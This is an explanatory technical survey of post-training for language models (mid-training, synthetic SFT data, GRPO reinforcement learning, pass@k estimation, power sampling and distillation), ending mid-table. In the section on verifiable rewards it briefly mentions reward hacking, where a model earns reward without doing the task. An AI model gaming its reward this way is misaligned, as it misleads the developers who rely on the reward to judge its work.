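# Where language models gain ability after pretraining: synthetic data, inference-time compute and agentic training

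## What happens to a language model after pretraining, and how gains are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run trillions of tokens through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any document, but it answers questions unevenly and has had almost no training in using tools.

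Language models improve after pretraining in three main ways. Developers train them on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote. They give them more inference-time compute, so that they reason at length or make several attempts before answering. They also use agentic training, in which models practise multi-step tasks in an environment with tools and a grader. Researchers disagree about which of these produces the gains, and about whether a gain from one enlarges the gains from the others. This is hard to settle, partly because developers usually apply all three to the same model.

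### The stages of training

Pretraining uses far more text than any later stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model in unusual detail, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for the mid-training that follows, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, for training on long documents.

Mid-training is a late stage of next-token prediction on text that developers choose for its reasoning, code or length. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, based on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Usage varies, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general data and is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

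Mid-training is a separate stage largely because of the length of its data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a whole code repository, or the record of an agent's work on one task, can run to tens or hundreds of thousands. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next stage, could include such long sequences, but a very long SFT stage can reduce what reinforcement learning (RL) later adds. The NVIDIA team therefore mid-trains on sequences of 256,000 tokens. About two thirds of its mixture is natural software data, such as repositories and proposed code changes, a quarter is earlier training data, and a tenth is records of agents at work.

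That last tenth is synthetic, and it seems to matter more than its size suggests. Singhal and colleagues varied the mid-training of copies of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, and gave every copy the same SFT. The copy without mid-training solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for models to fix. A copy given 100 billion tokens of mid-training without agent records solved 60.5%, and one whose mid-training included the records solved 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and differences of a point or two may be noise, so the natural data alone may have added nothing on this test.

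Model-generated material can enter training even earlier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a larger model, Super, with 120 billion parameters. Before any mid-training, NVIDIA trained Super for a trillion tokens to match the next-token probabilities of a bigger model, a form of distillation. It also generated about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents, and used a small part of it in a further 100 billion tokens of training. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but this stage mixed synthetic and natural text, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A base model in 2026 may therefore have already learned a good deal from other models, so comparisons that treat it as the product of human text alone need some care.

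In SFT the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. People once wrote most of these. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT, but that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. For Super, NVIDIA used other companies' models, taking mathematics and science solutions from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competitive programming from GLM-5.2. It discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. This kind of SFT teaches a model to reason at length as well as teaching it the content, so some of the inference-time compute the model later uses is a result of synthetic data. SFT can also include agentic examples. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes increasing their share of the SFT target tokens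 from 5.7% in the first stage to 68.9% in the last.

In RL, the model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than by imitating examples. A check or a judge assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Most agentic training happens at this stage. NVIDIA branched several specialists from one checkpoint of Super and trained one on terminal, software and search tasks that run in sandboxes, allowing up to two hours per attempt. It then merged the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and the relevant specialist scores each token by how much more or less probable it is under the specialist than under the student.

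After training ends, extra computation at the time of use can still raise a model's score. NVIDIA ran several agents in parallel and had the system verify its own work, which raised Super's score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or running a suite of tests on a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined a reward for accuracy with one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because long training against them tends to lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task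 as intended.

The algorithm used to train that model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another. One round goes as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of attempts at a problem. DeepSeekMath used 64 per problem and DeepSeek-R1 used 16.
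2. The grader gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each reward becomes an *advantage*, which measures how far the attempt did better or worse than its group:

   advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
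5. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one round. Some versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The updated model then starts on new problems.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group. If only one attempt were correct, it would get +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each, so a correct attempt gets a larger advantage when success is rarer.

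In this basic form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so if a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, that step becomes more likely along with the sound ones. DeepSeekMath also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gave better results but requires a model that can judge steps.

If all eight attempts are correct, the mean is 1, every reward equals it, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight are wrong. (The standard deviation is zero in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Either way, the problem contributes nothing to the parameter update, and the computation used for the attempts is wasted. *DAPO* (2025), a project led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided this by sampling extra problems and discarding those that the model got entirely right or entirely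 wrong. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Adding the filter as the last of five changes raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five.

GRPO thus works only on problems that the current model sometimes solves. If a model succeeds once in twenty tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 44% of the time (0.95 to the power of 16). If it never succeeds, the problem contributes nothing to training. RL can therefore start only with problems that the earlier stages have taught the model to solve at least occasionally. Clipping also limits how quickly unlikely tokens can gain probability. DAPO points out that, with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no encouragement to rise beyond 0.012 in a round, whereas one at 0.9 can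 rise freely. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit so that the model keeps trying unlikely tokens.

### pass@1 and pass@k

The simplest measure of a model's ability is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher. If pass@1 on a problem is 5% and attempts are independent, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%.

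In practice nobody knows the true chance, and evaluators have to estimate it from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the estimator now in general use. They generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized selections that contain no correct attempt. Take again eight attempts of which two are correct. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them miss both successes, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simple formula would give 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and the bias runs low.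 As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, the estimator itself assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model and that n is reasonably large relative to k.

A benchmark average doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@64 is still 5%. Researchers debating whether training adds abilities often use pass@k at large k because it detects solutions that a model produces only rarely.

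Pass@k is a poor guide to what a user gets, because someone has to pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues tested a code model, Codex-S, on 164 short programming problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 37.7% of them. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average token probability was chosen. Scores also depend on sampling settings. For one of their smaller models, a low temperature, which keeps the output close to the most probable tokens, was best for pass@1, while a much higher one was best for pass@100.

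### Starting model, token budget and harness

The same training can yield very different gains on different starting models. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch, varying one stage at a time. With the same SFT, a one-billion-parameter model scored 6.0% on a test of school mathematics if it had gone straight from general pretraining to SFT, and 21.0% if it had first had 50 billion tokens of further pretraining, most of them mathematical. The benefit of RL also grew with the amount of mathematical text in that intermediate stage. Without any such text, RL could leave the model below its SFT score on pass@16 or a majority vote among 16 answers. These models are tiny by current standards, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger ones. RL should still depend on the starting model, because a model that rarely succeeds gives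 the algorithm little to reinforce.

Token budgets are easier to overlook. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, from its base model with RL alone. After 8,200 steps, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that step. The final model reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 with single attempts and 86.7% with the consensus of several. Both figures come from the same parameters, so comparing one model's 86.7% with another's single-attempt score would attribute to training a gain that came from extra sampling.

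Agents also need a harness, the software that passes tool calls and results between the model and its environment. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 Super on SWE-bench Verified under six harnesses, with and without 65 billion tokens of mid-training. Both versions received the same short SFT.

| Harness | Without mid-training (%) | With mid-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Hermes | 59.8 | 63.2 |
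| Pi | 57.4 | 67.8 |
| OpenCode | 54.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Code | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Codex | 48.4 | 61.8 |

A researcher who tested only under OpenHands would conclude that mid-training did nothing, because the gain there is within run-to-run variation of about one point. Under Codex, the same mid-training raised the score by 13.4 points. The OpenHands figures come from a separate evaluation, so comparisons between that row and the others are less reliable than the gains within each row. Even so, much of what mid-training added here was the ability to work in an unfamiliar setting.

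The gain from a training stage also depends on the training that follows it. When Singhal and colleagues gave Super 280 billion tokens of mid-training, its DeepSWE score rose by 6.0 points when a short SFT followed (from 6.4% to 12.4%), but by 4.0 points when full SFT followed (from 11.7% to 15.7%), because the longer SFT supplied some of the same benefit. On SWE-bench Pro, the mid-trained model scored 2.1 points lower after full SFT than the model without mid-training.

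### From larger pretraining to agents

Until late 2024, language models improved mainly because developers pretrained larger networks on more text. Post-training mainly taught models to follow instructions and give answers that people preferred. This changed when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. OpenAI reported that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. It attributed the model's results to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to make productive use of its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer), but it did not publish the method.

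DeepSeek did publish one in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during RL, without SFT, and its responses grew steadily longer as it improved. Because its traces mixed languages and were hard to read, DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in four stages: SFT on a few thousand example conversations, RL, SFT on filtered model outputs and other data, and RL again. It then used R1's reasoning to train smaller models. This work already combined RL, long reasoning and synthetic data. Other laboratories followed, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the compute used for RL rose steeply from one generation of leading models to the next.

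The tasks then changed from mathematics problems, which call for one long response and a check at the end, to software and search tasks. In these, the model acts, reads what its tools return and acts again, sometimes for hours, and a grader inspects the outcome. By 2026 developers were preparing models for such work from mid-training onwards, as the Nemotron recipes illustrate.

There are five competing explanations for the gains. The first is that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has and makes them reliable. The second is that most of the gain comes from better training data, much of it written by models. The third is that most of it comes from longer reasoning at the time of use, which has to be repeated for every answer. The fourth is that practice with feedback teaches skills the base model did not have. The fifth is that better data, longer reasoning and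 practice reinforce one another, because stronger models produce better data and better attempts, which developers use to train even stronger models.

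## The view that post-training brings out abilities the model already has

On this view, a base model has already trained on a lot of worked mathematics, code and argument, so it can solve many problems, but only in a small fraction of its attempts. Post-training makes correct solutions common. If this is right, a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly everything its RL-trained version solves. Selecting the base model's most probable answers should also recover much of the gain from RL, and a few examples should be enough to get it to reason at length.

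### What base models solve when they get many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that another project had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested code and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already had some post-training. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They sampled between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k.

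The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but the base model passed it at higher k.

A separate experiment followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH.

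| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The crossover is also less universal than a reader might gather from the paper's summary. On MATH500, another set of competition problems, all six RL algorithms compared in the paper left pass@256 slightly above the base model's, but the scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference in either direction.

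The two models solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns and that, with these methods, the base model limits what the trained model can do. They suggest that better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment might overcome this limit. In their tests, distillation did extend what a model could solve.

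### Lucky guesses

One objection is that with a large k, a model can succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model that writes nonsense and then a plausible number could do better.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the RL-trained model. Their code experiments are stronger evidence against guessing, because a program can almost never pass a suite of tests by luck,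 and the curves crossed there too. However, the starting models in those experiments were an instruction-tuned model and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the result is weaker evidence about what pretraining alone supplies.

The objection still has force for AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, so the measure has errors, but it covers far more attempts than people could read. Guessing probably explains much of the crossover on short-answer mathematics.

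### How reinforcement learning could sharpen a model

Yue and colleagues propose that RL works only because pretraining already steers the model towards sensible attempts. A model could write vastly more texts than there are moves in a game like Go, so random exploration would almost never find a correct solution. In their account, pretraining also limits what the model can learn from RL, because attempts far from its usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. Training therefore raises the probability of correct answers that the model was already fairly likely to give, which researchers call sharpening.

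Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of its attempts and by method B in 1%. In a group of eight attempts, A succeeds at least once 83% of the time and B only 8% of the time. Training therefore reinforces A far more often, and B becomes rarer because the probabilities must sum to one. This does no harm on that problem, but the model may now fail another problem that only B can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It treats a model as a distribution over strategies that all problems share. Once the strategies are specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. If this happens on the hardest problems, the pass@k curves before and after the update must cross. Real networks can also change the strategies themselves, which this analysis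 leaves out.

There is some direct evidence for sharpening. Yue and colleagues measured how probable the RL-trained model's solutions were under the base model, for only two problems, and found that these solutions resembled the base model's own most probable ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so loss of randomness explains only part of the gap.

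### Sharpening a base model without training it

If RL only sharpens, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly and skip the training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They raise the probability p(x) of each complete answer x to a power α and rescale:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α, where the sum runs over all possible answers x′.

With α = 4, the value they used, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Sampling at a low temperature looks similar but sharpens one token at a time, ignoring what follows. Suppose token *a* leads to one answer with probability 0.4, while token *b* leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. At the matching temperature of 1/4, the model picks *b* 84% of the time, because *b* is more probable in total. Under the power distribution, it picks *a* 84% of the time, because *a* leads to the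 most probable answer.

Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities.

1. The base model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens, sampling at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
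3. The algorithm replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}, where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. A more probable rewrite thus tends to survive.
4. After ten such rewrites the text stays fixed, and the model starts the next block.

The method uses no grader or training data, but it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of the average length on MATH500. Karan and Du compare this to the compute used by one pass of GRPO training over a data set of the same size. Unlike training, which is done once, the sampler uses the extra compute for every answer.

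In the comparison, the GRPO model was trained only on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
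| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on code, which was not part of the GRPO training. Its large wins over GRPO on Phi are weaker evidence, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at code. Much of the gain can also be had by just lowering the temperature, which takes less compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature alone gained 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling. On the same test, power sampling kept the base model's variety. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's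 for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

Later work has obtained the result faster but made its explanation less certain. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, matched or beat GRPO with a sampler that cut the delay more than tenfold. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that none of these samplers reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In practice they search for probable text. A crude method that writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most probable did nearly as well. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for a power sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same base model to match the power distribution closely, it began giving very short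 answers, because short texts are more probable. These findings are still consistent with the idea that good reasoning is already among a base model's more probable outputs, but the power distribution itself no longer seems special.

Training can also give a model most of the gain from search without the search at inference time. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), choosing among 16 candidate answers added 12.4 points to the model's score before this training. After the model had trained towards its own sharpened distribution, it gained 11.6 of those points with a single answer. The training used no grader to mark answers right or wrong, so this is good evidence that sharpening alone can produce a gain of that size.

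### Long reasoning from a few hundred examples

Results from fine-tuning on very small data sets also support the view. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the team also controlled how long it reasoned. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the training solutions correct, so the examples can hardly have worked by teaching correct mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model gained the ability in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

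The choice of examples mattered. Under the same limit on reasoning length, training on the chosen 1,000 gave 50.0%, a random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7%, and all 59,000 gave 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples filtered from tens of millions of problems, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two teams report different scores for the model before fine-tuning because they sampled answers differently. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from a standard mathematics collection lowered the score to 6.5%. Ye and colleagues propose that sophisticated reasoning needs only a few good demonstrations if the model gained the necessary knowledge in pretraining and has room to reason at length. Their account thus attributes part of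 the gain to inference-time compute. Many of the examples in both projects came from stronger reasoning models, so both were also distillation on a very small scale.

Researchers have since found limits to what small sets of examples can teach. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) reports that more data keeps helping on the hardest AIME questions, with the score rising from 35.4% with 2,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000. It argues that a small set refines what a model already does well, but that the model needs more data to learn to solve problems beyond its current ability. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), which used 50 problems, lengthening the example solutions from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens helped only slightly. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examines s1's method of controlling reasoning length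 and attributes most of the apparent gain from longer reasoning to the low scores that result from cutting the model off early. Adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue contributed much less.

### What the view predicts

If pretraining supplies the ability, models with better pretraining should gain more from post-training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with less mathematics and code in its pretraining, on their 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. The two models also differed in their earlier post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Results from small models that Qi and colleagues trained from scratch also support the prediction. So does *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which pretraining loss predicted how well chess-playing models performed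 after RL.

RL should also narrow the variety of a model's answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed this in a seven-billion-parameter model. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute the drop to excessive training on problems the model can already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, where repeated attempts are most useful. But mild sharpening can raise pass@k at large k, as it did when Talwar and colleagues sharpened an instruction-tuned model with α = 1.5. The narrowing seems to depend on how far developers push the training.

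The view's strongest prediction is that RL cannot help on problems the base model never solves. This fits how GRPO works, since a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. The prediction is hard to test because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and would then look unable to solve it. Training on other problems may also raise the model's chance of success, since it uses the same parameters for all problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems with no success in 256 base-model attempts became solvable during ordinary RL, but pass@256 cannot distinguish a new ability from a very rare one that has become more common.

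## The view that better training data, much of it written by models, does most of the work

The data sets of about a thousand examples in *s1* and *LIMO* worked well only when someone had chosen the examples carefully. A second view of the gains extends this to every stage of training, holding that models become good at the tasks for which developers have collected or made good data, and that the training method matters less.

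Von Werra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, argues for this view from the history of programming and mathematics. Early models, trained on raw web text, wrote recipes and advertisements well but could hardly program. Models improved once developers trained them on the enormous public record of software work, including successive versions of programs and the discussions around them. For mathematics, developers searched the web again for university exercises and added synthetic material, and the Qwen2.5-Math team reported gathering up to a trillion tokens. Von Werra expects experimental science to be harder, because papers report results but seldom the failed experiments and discussions behind them.

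This history fits the data view, but it also fits others. Programs and mathematical answers are unusually easy to check automatically, so practice with feedback could also explain why these two fields advanced first. Experiments that change only the data are better evidence.

### How developers make synthetic data

A model that writes without source material tends to repeat itself. When von Werra asked Claude for short stories about a historic event, three of the four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Repeated training on such narrow output risks model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Developers therefore usually base the generated text on existing documents, check it, or do both.

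Developers can make training data by instructing a model to rewrite web documents in another form, such as a tutorial, a summary or a dialogue, while keeping the facts. They then mix the results with ordinary web text. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity in 2019, which is reworded but keeps the same total and the same share of solar power. Tramel also cites a study of more than 1,000 models, in which a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given level of performance 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Purely synthetic text did not beat web text.

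**Writing questions and answers from documents.** This method produces exercises rather than new versions of a text.

1. A model reads a passage, for example one about the Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a ring.
2. It writes a question that the passage suggests but does not answer, such as which product two particular compounds will form.
3. A model answers the question with its reasoning written out, without access to the passage.
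4. The question, reasoning and answer become a training example.

Withholding the passage in step 3 makes the answer depend on knowledge and reasoning instead of copying. According to Tramel, NVIDIA made nine million examples this way, and adding them as 4% to 8% of a training mixture raised scores in science, mathematics and programming.

Developers can create training data by having a model attempt each problem several times and keeping the solutions that pass an automatic check. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. About 24,000 of the 80,000 attempts will be correct. The probability that all eight attempts at a problem fail is 0.7^8, or 5.8%, so about 94% of the problems will have at least one correct solution to train on.

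Real success rates vary from problem to problem. If the rate were 55% on half the problems and 5% on the other half, the developer would still get 24,000 correct traces, but 22,000 of them would come from the easier half, and only 67% of the problems would have at least one. A developer can correct for this by limiting the number of traces per problem or making more attempts at the hard ones.

The check can also make the data more accurate than the model that wrote it. If a model is right 30% of the time and the check removes its wrong answers, every final answer left in the data set is right, so training on that set can raise pass@1 above 30%. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer still passes the check.

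In the simplest form of **distillation**, a teacher model writes answers and the student learns to imitate them through SFT. This requires only the teacher's text, which anyone with access to the model can collect. But the student trains on the teacher's text and later has to continue its own, so after a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training did not cover.

On-policy distillation, which NVIDIA used to merge its specialist models, addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. For an answer y to a prompt x, training reduces the following quantity, averaged over the student's answers:

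loss = Σ_t [log p_student(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the text before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, that position adds log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The average, known as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Unlike basic GRPO, this method gives the student a separate signal for every token.

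The method needs the teacher's probabilities, and a company that buys only text from a rival's model does not get them. Most versions also require both models to divide text into the same tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) aims to remove that restriction.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested rewriting on a large scale. The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and models with three and eight billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The synthetic mixtures were 60% web text and 40% synthetic text. On 14 short question-answering tests, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% when trained with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with the best rival synthetic set and 56.6% with web text alone.

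The BeyondWeb model matched the web-text model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, and the company bases its claim of 7.7 times faster training on this result. That figure excludes the computation needed to write the synthetic text. Tramel estimates that including it brings total computation to 17% of the web-text run's, or 14% with a smaller rewriting model, a reduction of about six or seven times.

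BeyondWeb also started from better documents than the web-text model, so rewriting cannot account for the whole difference. A smaller experiment separated the two effects by training one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half from high-quality web text and half from low-quality web text. The average score was 45.6% when the low-quality half was left unchanged and 48.6% when it was rewritten.

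In this work, the gain did not come from a stronger teacher. The team used four models as rewriters, with general test scores ranging from 59.6% to 66.6%. Their students scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the best student learned from the weakest rewriter. Rewriter size mattered a little more, as rewriters with one, three and eight billion parameters produced students that scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. The gain was not self-improvement either, because every rewriter was a finished model that had already learned from far more text than the student.

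Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, came much closer to self-improvement. They used no outside model to write text.

1. They pretrained a model on a fixed collection of documents.
2. They found pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and code that implements it. A small outside model measured the similarity.
3. They trained the pretrained model further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
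4. This model wrote new documents from those in the collection, and the team pretrained on the real and synthetic text together.

The comparison model was trained on the same number of tokens, reached by repeating the real text about 20 times. A third model had access to much more real text, up to 482 billion tokens. The gains below are in percentage points of average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

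| Model size and training tokens | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Score with repetition (%) | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 200 billion | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
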